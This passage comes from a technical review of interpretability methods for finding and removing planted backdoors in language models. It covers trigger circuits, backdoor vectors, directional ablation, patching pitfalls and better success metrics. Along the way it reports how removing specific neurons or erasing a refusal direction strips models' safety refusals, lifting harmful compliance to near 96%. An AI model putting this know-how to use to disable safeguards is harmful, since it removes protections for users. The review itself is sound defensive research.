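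*SafeSeek* provides most of the data for this comparison. In the original Llama model, removing a particular 0.32% of the neurons raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.1%. The set removed to stop the refusal backdoor contains 0.42% of the neurons. If the two sets were unrelated, they would share about 19 of the model's roughly 1.4 million neurons. An overlap of several hundred would suggest that the backdoor reuses the mechanism for ordinary refusals, but *SafeSeek* doesn't report the overlap.

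### Training stage, behaviour or unit

The two studies also differ in when the backdoor entered the model, what it does and which components the researchers counted. Any of these differences might explain why one found shared components and the other reported separate ones.

Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining on trillions of tokens, while *SafeSeek* used LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Long training might make a trigger share components with ordinary language processing, and a short fine-tune might add separate ones. The reverse is also plausible, since a short fine-tune has little time to build anything new. A proper test, which none of the studies discussed here runs, would plant the same backdoor both ways and measure the overlap each time.

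Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They studied up to eight backdoors in each of six models, training each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Gaperon-8B, the two language triggers came from pretraining and the others from a short further round of training. Teaching the model to ignore one language trigger also disabled the other, and it weakened a later backdoor that makes the output lowercase. Removing the lowercase backdoor also weakened the language triggers. Backdoors learned at different stages of training can therefore depend on something in common.

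That common part might only be a response to strange phrases, because every trigger was three unusual words. Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger in Llama-3.1-8B with ten owl emojis. Training the model to ignore the French trigger had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but training it to ignore the emojis noticeably affected the French backdoor. The researchers compared backdoors with each other rather than with ordinary behaviour, and they didn't use LoRA, so the training-stage explanation remains untested.

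How much a backdoor shares with ordinary behaviour might depend on what it makes the model do. Switching languages draws on an ability that the model uses all the time, while a wrong label or a fixed refusal, like the one in *SafeSeek*, might need fewer of the model's existing components. Bouger and colleagues found a difference of this kind. Backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived when the model learned to ignore other kinds of trigger. However, removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others, so they don't seem to be entirely separate.

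Fine-tuned backdoors can share components even when they produce quite different behaviours. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) used a pretrained sparse autoencoder to compare original and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of these features completely stopped a refusal backdoor that had not been used to select them. Amplifying it on prompts without the trigger produced refusals 39% of the time.

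This makes it less likely that every fine-tuned refusal backdoor has a private circuit, but it doesn't establish that ordinary refusals use the same feature. Using a pretrained dictionary doesn't establish this either, because the dictionary can only represent a new signal with its existing features, even if the model didn't use them that way before. It is still unknown whether refusal or mislabelling backdoors share fewer components with ordinary behaviour than language-switching backdoors do, and Lasnier and colleagues leave harmful backdoors to future work.

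Of these explanations, only the choice of unit has been tested directly, and only on one side. A head can write in up to 128 dimensions, so the trigger and ordinary text could use different dimensions of the same head. They would then appear to share components when compared by head, but not when compared by a finer unit. But the *SafeSeek* search over whole heads cut the refusal backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) to 6.6% in Llama with little damage elsewhere. Accuracy on school mathematics went from 72.5% to 72.9%, and the general-knowledge score fell by less than a point. Using heads as the unit therefore doesn't by itself mean that removing a backdoor will badly damage ordinary behaviour.

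Completing the test would require repeating Lasnier and colleagues' comparison with a finer unit than attention heads. The closest existing evidence comes from the sparse features that Antoun and colleagues found in the same 8B model. At layer 15, one feature fired on nearly every triggered prompt and hardly ever on ordinary translation requests. The French backdoor therefore looks specific at the level of features in the middle of the model, but shared at the level of heads near the end. Because the two studies differ in both unit and depth, they don't show which one explains the different results, but there is good reason to suspect depth.

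### From a hidden signal to shared output

Kulumba and colleagues found that language probes missed the trigger signal in the middle layers of Gaperon-8B, although the model went on to write ordinary French. A small invented example shows how both can be true. Describe the residual stream at the last position by two coordinates, one that is high in ordinary French text and one that is high after the trigger:

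| Input | State (x₁, x₂) | Probe reads x₁ | Late neuron: max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary French | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| English with trigger | (0, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary English | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The probe classifies the triggered prompt as English because the trigger's signal lies at right angles to the coordinate the probe reads. The late neuron responds to both coordinates and writes to a single direction that promotes French words, so triggered prompts and ordinary French look alike after this neuron. Deleting the neuron would stop the language switch but also damage ordinary French, whereas setting x₂ to zero before the neuron would stop only the switch. Attention heads can merge signals in the same way, because a head's matrices can map two different inputs to similar outputs.

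Antoun and colleagues found signs of this change near the end of Gaperon-8B. After the last layer, the best feature for the French trigger still fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but those prompts accounted for only 19% of its activations. It mostly promoted common French words. Removing it and two other candidate features did not suppress the switch to French, and the rate of French output rose from 71% to 77%. Removing the features selected at layer 15 had almost eliminated the switch.

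The evidence that the last MLP is shared is less direct. Kulumba and colleagues write that it processes the trigger signal and natural French indiscriminately, but they patched it only in experiments with real and scrambled triggers. They used ordinary French sentences only to train and check their probes. Different neurons in that MLP could handle the two cases and still write similar outputs. Lasnier and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the heads they identified in layers 27 and 30 are shared output components, because their patching experiments covered both triggered and ordinary text.

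If the signals do merge late, editing before they merge does the least damage to ordinary behaviour. This requires that an engineer can remove the trigger signal without disturbing the rest of the state, and Kulumba and colleagues leave open whether that is possible. Running the same edit at layer 15 and at layer 30, and comparing the damage to ordinary French at equal ASR, would show how much damage the earlier edit avoids.

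## Testing whether one direction captures the circuit

If a trigger signal lay along a single direction, an engineer could erase that direction and leave the rest of the state alone. The closest published test on a backdoored model comes from Yu and colleagues, who built a backdoor vector from their top-ranked heads and used it to switch backdoors on and off. The vector works well in several of their six cases, but a vector can switch a backdoor on and off even if the backdoor uses more than one dimension.

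### The backdoor vector

The vector is the sum of the average triggered outputs of the 32 highest-ranked heads:

`V_b = Σ ā_ij`

where `ā_ij` is the average output of head j in layer i at the last position. Yu and colleagues then change the residual stream at that position, in one layer. On a trigger-free prompt they add the vector (`h + V_b`) to see whether the backdoor fires, and on a triggered prompt they subtract it (`h − V_b`) to see whether the backdoor stops. *SafeSeek* restates this with an adjustable coefficient λ in front of the vector. The original tests correspond to λ = 1 and λ = −1.

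They repeated this across the layers. The table gives the highest ASR they found for addition and the lowest for subtraction, in percent. The "random" columns use vectors built from 32 randomly chosen heads.

| Model and backdoor | No trigger | Vector added | Random added | With trigger | Vector subtracted | Random subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, label | 0.00 | 48.39 | 1.94 | 100.00 | 1.61 | 92.29 |
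| Llama, refusal | 0.00 | 66.02 | 1.25 | 100.00 | 4.69 | 89.84 |
| Llama, jailbreak | 0.00 | 85.16 | 6.71 | 75.78 | 0.39 | 71.41 |
| Qwen, label | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.65 | 91.94 | 0.00 | 89.68 |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.00 | 48.05 | 3.59 | 100.00 | 25.00 | 93.36 |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 0.00 | 26.56 | 0.63 | 78.91 | 55.86 | 73.13 |

The abstract reports that the vector can raise ASR to about 100% or lower it to about 0%, but only the label backdoor in Qwen reaches both figures. Subtracting the vector left less than 5% of the original ASR in four of the six cases, but left 71% for Qwen's jailbreak backdoor.

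Some of these results are stronger evidence than others, because nonsense output counts as a success for the jailbreak backdoor and as a failure for the other two. Broken output may therefore account for part of the 85.16% after adding the vector in Llama, but it can't explain the low 0.39% after subtracting it. For the label and refusal backdoors, adding the vector gives the stronger evidence, since a damaged model is unlikely to produce the exact refusal sentence.

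Even with the 100% result for Qwen's label backdoor, the vector might imitate the trigger, or it might promote the word "World" for any article. Only sports articles were relabelled as "World" in the poisoned data, so adding the vector to business articles and comparing the result with the real trigger's effect there would help to distinguish the two.

The random baseline makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of the residual stream would have the same effect. The text describes the baseline as an average over ten random groups, while the table's caption calls it the best performance. The numbers fit an average, because a single group tested on 62 sports articles could not score 0.65% when one article is already about 1.6%. But an average doesn't show how much the groups varied. The 6.71% for the jailbreak backdoor could mean that one group reached 67% and the other nine had no effect.

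Yu and colleagues also don't report matching the lengths of the vectors. A head with a large output is more likely to rank highly, so the top 32 heads probably sum to a longer vector than 32 random heads. If the backdoor vector had a length of 20 and a random vector had a length of 5, the random vector would push the state only a quarter as far. Scaling both to the same length would show how much of the difference comes from direction.

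Choosing the best layer separately for each cell also favours the vector. With 256 prompts, picking the highest-scoring of 32 equally good layers would typically add about six points or less, which can't explain a rise from 0 to 66%. But because the layers were chosen separately, the table doesn't show that any single layer works for both addition and subtraction. For Llama's jailbreak backdoor, addition worked best at layer 5 and subtraction at layer 16. One plausible reason is that after an early subtraction, later heads can still read the trigger tokens and write the signal again.

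The vector had almost no effect after layer 27, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that it represents a feature of the early and middle layers. That would mean the vector doesn't simply promote the planted words, since a vector that did so should work well near the output. However, the norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so a vector of fixed norm becomes a smaller share of it. Testing larger values of λ in the late layers would distinguish between these explanations.

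`V_b` also includes whatever the heads write on every prompt, because it sums their whole outputs on triggered prompts. Suppose a head writes (3, 1) with the trigger and (3, 0) without it. The trigger accounts only for (0, 1), but subtracting the head's average triggered output also removes the 3. Subtracting the heads' average outputs on control prompts from `V_b` first would remove this shared part.

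### Subtracting, erasing and patching

Subtracting a vector moves the state along a single line. The subtraction can stop the backdoor even if the backdoor signal does not lie on that line, as an invented example with two coordinates shows.

Suppose the state is (1, 1) on every control prompt. The trigger changes it to (4, 1) for recipe requests and to (1, 4) for coding requests, and the model refuses if either coordinate exceeds 2. The signal therefore uses two dimensions. Now take the vector v = (3, 3) and the unit vector along it, u = (0.71, 0.71). There are three ways to use them on a triggered prompt:

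- **Subtract the vector:** `h − v`.
- **Erase the direction:** `h − (u·h)u`, which sets the component along u to zero. The usual name for this is directional ablation.
- **Patch the component:** `h + (u·c − u·h)u`, where c is the matching control state. This gives the component along u its control value and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

| Operation | Recipe request | Coding request | Does the model refuse? |
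|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | Yes |
| Subtract v | (1, −2) | (−2, 1) | No |
| Erase u | (1.5, −1.5) | (−1.5, 1.5) | No |
| Patch u | (2.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 2.5) | Yes |

Subtracting v stops the refusal because v is twice the average shift that the trigger causes, which is (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting only the average shift would give the same states as patching, and the model would still refuse. Adding v to the state of a control prompt gives (4, 4), which also causes a refusal. Adding or subtracting v thus switches the backdoor on or off, as in the results of Yu and colleagues, although v matches neither of the two signals.

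Erasing the direction is usually a stricter test than subtraction because it doesn't depend on the length of v. It gives the wrong answer here because ordinary states also have a component along u, and setting that component to zero pushes the state below its control value, which weakens both coordinates. Patching avoids this and shows that the difference along u is not enough to account for the refusal. No single direction would pass, for the same reason as in the earlier example of a head that writes along three dimensions.

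Subtraction can also fail when the signal is one-dimensional. If the trigger adds 3 along u on some prompts and 9 on others, subtracting 3 leaves 6 on the second group. Erasing or patching the component along u would remove the trigger's contribution in both groups. So neither the 55.86% that remained in Qwen's jailbreak backdoor nor the 0.00% for its label backdoor shows whether the signal lies along a single direction.

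### What the refusal study tested

Directional ablation is best known for its use on ordinary refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024) studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. At each layer and each position after the instruction, they subtracted the average state on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They used separate validation prompts to choose one of these difference vectors, then tested it on new instructions.

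Adding the vector at its original layer, at every token position, tested whether the direction was sufficient for refusal, and the models refused harmless requests. Erasing the direction at every layer and position, both before and after each MLP, tested whether it was necessary, and refusals of harmful requests fell sharply. Erasing it everywhere stops a later head or MLP from writing the component back, which subtracting it at one layer cannot do.

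How much refusals fell could depend on the context. Llama-2-7B-chat, one of the models that Yu and colleagues later backdoored, gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests after the direction was erased from its weights. With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, the erased model gave harmful answers to 22.6%. A direction can therefore look necessary for refusal under one set of prompts even though the model still refuses under another.

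Later work suggests that "single direction" is too strong a description of refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used optimisation to find directions that, in most models, induced refusals slightly better than the difference in averages did. It also describes refusal using cones that span several directions, so a direction that works may not be the only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same addition and erasure to test whether a direction is relevant, but doesn't claim that the direction mediates refusal.

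*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes the problem with setting a component to zero that appeared in the two-coordinate example. Erasing a direction removes the linearly readable information along it, but the resulting state may not resemble anything the model normally produces. Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produced nonsense after this kind of erasure. For a backdoor, setting the component to its average on control prompts is safer than setting it to zero.

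### Low-rank substitutes and the bottleneck

The low rank of the rank-1 and rank-2 substitutes that Lamparth and Reuel built for MLPs is weak evidence of how many dimensions the whole backdoor signal has. A substitute's rank limits only what that module adds to the residual stream, and everything already in the stream passes around the module unchanged. If the state (4, 1) arrives at a module and a rank-1 substitute adds (2, 0), later layers receive (6, 1) and can still use both coordinates.

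The fitted directions may also reflect ordinary sentiment more than the trigger. A better test would patch the residual stream's component along the fitted direction. If the backdoor survived, the rank-1 substitute would be useful for controlling the backdoor but would miss part of the signal.

The single-position bottleneck has the opposite limitation, since it can't show how many dimensions the trigger signal uses. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the whole 4,096-dimensional state, so they would have got the same result whether the signal used one dimension or a thousand. Their failed language probes don't narrow this down either, because a probe for ordinary French can miss a trigger signal with any number of dimensions.

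Still, the bottleneck is a convenient place to look for a direction because an experimenter can patch part of one state without searching across positions.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching a component can also be misleading, because it can change the output through a pathway that the model was not using, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

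Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x from input to output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with x but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could change the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit.

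Suppose x is 5 with a trigger and 1 without it, so the hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). We patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0), by copying the component along it from the triggered run into the control run. This adds 2 to each of the first two units and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as with the trigger, even though the third unit, the only one that normally affects the output, still holds 1. The patch used the difference between the runs in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

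This can easily happen in MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in the layer-8 MLP that would make the model complete a sentence with the wrong one of two names. They then tested it on sentences with new names and templates. The scores below show the percentage reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. A score above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

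| What the experimenters patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the part does not affect the three heads that copy the name. In the MLP, patching one direction had a large effect, even though patching the whole hidden state slightly helped the model. Removing the disconnected part made the direction's effect smaller. In the residual stream, all three patches gave consistent results. Patching 100 dimensions in the MLP showed the same pattern as patching one direction there. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

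They also showed that rank-1 edits to MLP weights can use the same kind of pathway. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, an established method for rewriting facts behaved much like an intervention along one direction, and that intervention stopped working without its disconnected part. A successful rank-1 edit to an MLP is therefore weak evidence that the MLP stored the original fact, and the same caution should apply when using such edits to locate a backdoor.

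Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion, because a correct direction can also depend on a disconnected part. They point out that even the third unit of the three-unit network fails the test. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part of (0, −0.4, 0.8), because raising the third unit by 0.8 and lowering the second by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged. Patching only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), keeps 20% of the effect and gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

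Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A percentage reduction in preference can look large even when behaviour stays the same. For example, lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that three such components together would be enough to change the prediction.

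The reply shows that removing the disconnected part isn't a reliable test alone. It is less successful at explaining why one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than the whole hidden state. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, though they think this is unlikely. Either way, a direction that has a larger effect than the whole state containing it needs further checks before anyone treats it as the model's usual mechanism.

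Wu and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 controlled the name choice as predicted in about 70% of cases. Directions fitted to individual heads in that layer each scored 0%, and the two most important heads together scored less than 20%. A signal can thus be spread across many heads and still lie mostly along one direction in their sum. The small contributions of individual heads to the backdoor circuit in Gaperon-8B therefore do not rule out a single direction there.

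The backdoor vector is less prone to this problem than a trained MLP direction, because Yu and colleagues didn't optimise it and applied it to the residual stream. It may still act on dormant directions, because the part of `V_b` that the heads write on every prompt doesn't distinguish triggered from control runs, yet adding or subtracting it could change the output.

### A protocol for one direction

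A convincing test would combine several of these precautions:

1. **Use separate prompts for each stage.** Fit the direction on one set of triggered and control prompts, choose the layer and strength on a second, and report results on a third. Controls should include fake or scrambled triggers, like those of Lasnier and colleagues and Kulumba and colleagues, so that the direction doesn't merely detect odd text.
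2. **Test necessity at all layers.** On triggered prompts, set the component to its average control value at every layer and position. One fixed direction may not be enough, because the signal can change as it moves through the model. Yu and colleagues found that classifiers trained to detect triggered prompts at one layer worked best on neighbouring layers, and transferred widely only after about layer 17. If the direction changes, the experimenter should fit one per layer.
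3. **Test sufficiency with a realistic value.** On control prompts, set the component to a value from triggered runs. Adding a much longer vector might produce the behaviour in a way that the trigger never does.
4. **Match the random controls.** For addition, random vectors should have the same length as the fitted one. For erasure, they should remove a similar amount. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically contains only 1/64 of a state's length, so erasing it may be harmless simply because there is little to erase.
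5. **Compare rank 1 with higher ranks.** Patch the best one, two, four and eight directions, then the whole state, and plot a continuous score such as the logit difference. If one direction recovers nearly as much as the whole state in both tests, it captures the signal at that point. If the score keeps rising, the signal has more dimensions. Random subspaces of the same size provide the baseline.

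*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) comes close to this standard for a different behaviour, in which a model's responses sometimes derail. The researchers fitted a direction at layer 40 on each half of their data, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. They then erased the fitted direction at all 80 layers and compared the result with erasing a random direction. Erasing the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses in one half and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour remained. Erasing the fitted direction left nine derailed responses in one half and five in the other, so the direction accounted for most of the behaviour but not all.

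The table compares that study and the refusal study with the main backdoor studies.

| Study | Separate test prompts | Control | Removal at all layers | Ranks compared | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | No | Random heads, no reported length matching | No | One vector | Both, with a fixed vector |
| Lamparth and Reuel | No | A different module | No | A few low ranks | Partly, for modules |
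| Kulumba and colleagues | No direction fitted | Scrambled trigger | One layer at a time | Whole state only | Both, for the whole state |
| Antoun and colleagues | Yes, for steering | Trigger-free dictionaries | No | One feature and up to ten | Both for French |
| Arditi and colleagues (refusal) | Yes | Unedited model | Yes | One direction | Both |
| *From Behavior to Mechanism* (derailing) | Yes | Random direction | Yes | One direction | Both |

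The "No" for Yu and colleagues is based on *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, which reports that Yu and colleagues evaluated the refusal backdoor on inputs from fine-tuning. That replication also shows why the layer should be chosen using separate prompts and a suitable score. In Llama, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest attack success rate, but subtracting it at layer 11 gave the most good answers.

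Among the backdoor studies, Antoun and colleagues come closest to comparing ranks, since they removed both single features and sets of up to ten. But removing their best feature at layer 15 of Gaperon-8B probably erased nearly the whole state at the last trigger token, so the test doesn't isolate one direction. As a useful safeguard, they counted a removal only if the dictionary's full reconstruction still triggered the language switch at least half the time.

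An experimenter could run the missing test by patching only the component along the same feature's direction in the original state at layer 15, leaving the other 4,095 dimensions unchanged. If the switch to French then failed about as often as it does when the whole state is replaced, Gaperon-8B would provide the first good case of a backdoor signal that one direction captures, at least at that layer.

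## Judging whether an edit removed the backdoor

In Gaperon it is easy to see whether an edit stopped the backdoor, because the model either continues in French or doesn't. A refusal is harder to judge because it can be worded in many ways. Yu and colleagues used an exact-match attack success rate (ASR), which counts only the planted wording, beginning with "I am sorry". If an edited model still refuses but begins with "We are sorry", the refusal isn't counted and the backdoor appears to be gone.

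The head ranking makes this failure likely, because some of the top heads may raise the planted sentence's probability only by favouring "I" as the first word. Zeroing those heads lowers the logit for "I" at the start of the reply, but the model may then open with the next most likely word, such as "We" or "Sorry", and still refuse.

### Sorting replies by what they do

The independent replication of the refusal experiments measured how often this happens. It used the published code to plant the same backdoor in the same two models, then repeated the head ablation and the vector subtraction. Each condition had 256 test prompts, drawn from the same instruction dataset as the fine-tuning prompts but not overlapping with them.

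Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, sorted the replies into four categories. "Good" replies are appropriate and accurate. "Strange" replies contain an appropriate answer along with something irrelevant or a small typo. "Wrong" replies are false, miss the question or break an instruction. The fourth category is refusals.

The replication's author labelled 280 replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 256 of them (91.4%). After reading the judge's reasoning, the author attributed 13 of the 24 disagreements to the judge and 11 to human error. If both were right whenever they agreed, the judge's accuracy was 95.4%. The judge is accurate enough to detect differences of tens of percentage points, but not of two or three.

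With 32 heads zeroed in Llama, 167 of 256 replies to triggered prompts (65%) contained the exact sentence, close to the 70% that Yu and colleagues reported. By that measure, ablation had stopped the backdoor on roughly 30% of prompts, but judged by the content of the replies, it had stopped it on about 1%. Another 58 replies contained some variation of "We are sorry", and nearly all of the remaining 31 must have failed in some other way.

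Ablation did slightly better in Qwen. As more heads were zeroed, the model gave more good answers to triggered prompts, but also more wrong ones.

Yu and colleagues saw Qwen's ASR rise between 16 and 32 zeroed heads, but in the replication it fell from 94% to 81% on prompts from the fine-tuning data. Differences of about ten points between two such conditions therefore mean little.

### The behavioural attack success rate

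To score the return of normal behaviour, the replication defines a behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

`BASR = 1 − (good answers after the edit) / (good answers expected without the trigger)`

Both terms are shares of all replies, which matters because these models often answer badly even without a trigger. Llama gave good answers to only 65.63% of ordinary prompts, so an edit that restored this share would have fully succeeded.

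With the backdoor vector subtracted at the best layer, Llama gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts. Its BASR therefore fell from 100% to 53.6% (1 − 30.47/65.63). The table gives the results for both models.

| Model | Good answers after the edit | Good answers expected | BASR before | BASR after | Reduction in BASR | Reduction in exact-match ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 30.47% | 65.63% | 100.00% | 53.6% | 46% | 95% |
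| Qwen | 20.70% | 73.83% | 99.47% | 72.0% | 28% | 75% |

BASR measures how far an edit falls short of restoring normal answers, which isn't quite the same as how much of the backdoor remains. If an edit reduced every reply to gibberish, BASR would be 100% even though the model produced no more planted refusals, so it helps to report refusals separately, as the replication does. BASR also compares totals rather than individual prompts, so a model could lose some good answers, gain others and still get a perfect score.

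### Why the best layer changed

Llama's replies explain why its best layer moved from 20 to 11 under the better score. With the vector subtracted at layer 20, 69.5% of the replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that." The edit had mostly changed the opening words. Subtracting the vector at layer 11 instead produced about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals.

The fall from 95% to 46% understates the problem because the first figure comes from layer 20 and the second from layer 11. If layer 11 gave 30.47% good answers and layer 20 gave about a tenth of that, the edit at layer 20 restored only about 5% of the expected good answers. An engineer who chose the layer by ASR would have believed the backdoor was almost gone, even though the model still failed on nearly every triggered prompt.

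This may be because Llama's refusal is largely determined by layer 20, so a later edit can only change the wording. The residual stream also grows with depth, which could contribute by weakening the vector in later layers.

### Damage to ordinary answers

Zeroed heads stay zeroed on every prompt, so an edit can harm users who never enter the trigger. Once two heads were zeroed in Qwen, the model gave fewer good answers to ordinary prompts and began to refuse some harmless requests, but exact-match ASR on triggered prompts didn't fall until four were zeroed. In Llama, answers to ordinary prompts got worse with 32 heads zeroed, the only setting that had any benefit.

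It is odd that removing heads chosen for promoting a refusal would cause new refusals. This may happen because zero is an unusual output for these heads, and replacing each head's output with its average on trigger-free prompts would test that. The replication reports results on ordinary prompts only for ablation, so the side effects of subtracting the vector remain unclear.

These results cover one backdoor in two models, with a single training run for each. The fine-tuning data had already worsened Qwen's ordinary answers before any edit. The wording problem applies mainly to backdoors that produce a fixed sentence. The label backdoor has only four possible answers, but a model that stops answering "World" might still not answer "Sports".

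An ICLR reviewer had objected that Yu and colleagues didn't report how their edits affect usability. The abstract of the ICML version doesn't address this objection, since it mentions neither answer quality nor general benchmarks.

*SafeSeek* also reports ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, on triggered prompts. In Llama-3.1, the neuron removal that stopped the refusal backdoor raised this score from 2.9 to 52.7. The recovery looks complete compared with the 50.1 that the model scored on triggered prompts before poisoning, but the new score is only about two thirds of the 80.2 that the poisoned model scored on ordinary prompts. The second comparison may be too strict, because fine-tuning probably taught the model to imitate the style of the reference answers.

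The ASR and ROUGE results in *SafeSeek* also favour different edits. Removing neurons gave an ASR of 0.0%, while removing whole heads left it at 6.6% but gave a higher ROUGE score, 63.4. Removing both gave the highest ROUGE score, 74.6, but lowered the school mathematics score by about seven points. ROUGE is a rough measure because a good answer can use different words from the reference, but it does show when a model has collapsed. The variant that had broken Llama scored 0.0 on both ROUGE and ASR.

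### The largest effect and the best place to edit

In the replication, the best layer depended on how one scored the edit. More generally, patching may not identify the best layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on factual knowledge in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They took 652 facts that the model answered correctly, such as the city where a landmark stands. For each fact, they corrupted the subject's name with noise, restored the MLP outputs around a given layer, and measured how much this brought back the correct answer. They then edited the same layer with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to an MLP matrix, to make the model give a false answer.

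They scored an edit by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved:

`rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)`

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If the best place to edit were the place where patching had the largest effect, the two measurements should rise together. At layer 6, the standard layer for this method, they had a correlation of −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching result raised this only to 94.8%.

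Part of this result reflects how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score exceeded 96% at every tested layer except the last, so little variation was left for patching to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to removing a backdoor, and the patching result never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

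An edit in one layer may be able to override information stored in another. For example, suppose layer 5 writes +3 along a direction that makes the model refuse. An edit that makes layer 9 write −3 along the same direction cancels the signal, even though layer 9 played no part in the backdoor. The edit's success therefore doesn't show where the signal came from.

A site with a large patching effect is a poor place to edit if ordinary behaviour also depends on it, which may be true of the last MLP in Gaperon-8B.

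*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) shows that a successful edit can mislead researchers about where a behaviour is located. The study optimised edits to make a model more truthful, first at heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness and then at 16 random heads. Editing the random heads worked just as well. The selected heads had looked much better than random ones under a simpler edit that wasn't optimised. An optimised backdoor edit therefore needs a control in which the same kind of edit is optimised at random sites.

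Patching results sometimes indicate where to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the correlation across layers between patching effect and edit success was 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in another. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports that fine-tuning only the layers identified by causal tests sometimes worked nearly as well as training many more parameters, but the depth at which the causal effect peaked did not predict which model families this would happen in.

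Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied errors in which a model writes the wrong plus or minus sign during a calculation. In all five models they tested, most of these errors formed in the last quarter of the layers, but the effect of editing differed greatly between models. Subtracting one direction corrected 13 of 14 minus-sign errors on one task in Llama-3.3-70B, but almost none in Phi-4. In Phi-4, about 15 layers wrote the sign redundantly, and the wrong sign's margin over the correct one was much larger.

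This warning is useful for backdoors because a redundant signal may survive an edit that looks well placed. No study seems to have repeated the comparison by Hase and colleagues on a backdoor, measuring both the patching effect and the edit result at every layer. Until one does, a small trial edit may be a better guide than patching. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that the response to a weak steering intervention predicted the effects of stronger ones much better than location measurements did.

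### Removing a backdoor without removing refusals

An edit can suppress the planted behaviour, preserve benchmark scores and still make the model less safe. Kim, Lampos and Drayson found this when they removed a backdoor direction from the weights of Qwen3-4B (*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, 2026). The backdoor steered the sentiment of replies, but its direction overlapped with directions the model uses for ordinary refusals. Removing the backdoor direction alone made the model's output more harmful.

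The NEEDLE method removes the backdoor direction while preserving each module's output along four refusal directions. A two-dimensional example shows why this preservation is needed. Let the backdoor direction be b = (0.6, 0.8) and the refusal direction be r = (1, 0), and suppose a module outputs (2, 1). The output's component along b is 2. Erasing only that component gives (0.8, −0.6), which also reduces the refusal component from 2 to 0.8.

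NEEDLE instead makes the change along the part of b at right angles to r, which is u = (0, 0.8):

`w_new = w − u (b·w) / |u|²`

The result is (2, −1.5). Its component along b is zero and its refusal component is still 2, but the change has length 2.5 instead of 2. The closer the backdoor direction is to the refusal direction, the shorter u becomes and the larger the change has to be. If u had length 0.1, the change would have length 20.

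Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with other defences on ASR, general ability, safety and KL divergence, which measures how much the edit changes the model's output probabilities on ordinary prompts. NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR and the lowest KL divergence, with little change in ability or safety. Measuring KL divergence doesn't require deciding in advance which abilities might suffer.

The conclusion that a single direction largely captures backdoor behaviour is encouraging, but the method fits a separate direction at each layer from 12 to 34, so it doesn't establish that one fixed direction is enough. It estimates each direction from the tokens of the model's replies, so the direction may represent writing the planted reply as much as recognising the trigger. The method also requires a known trigger.

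### A checklist for edits

A test of a backdoor edit should cover at least the following:

1. Recovery of the right answer. Compare the edited model's reply to each triggered prompt with the unedited model's reply to the same prompt without the trigger. Count refusals, wrong answers and gibberish separately.
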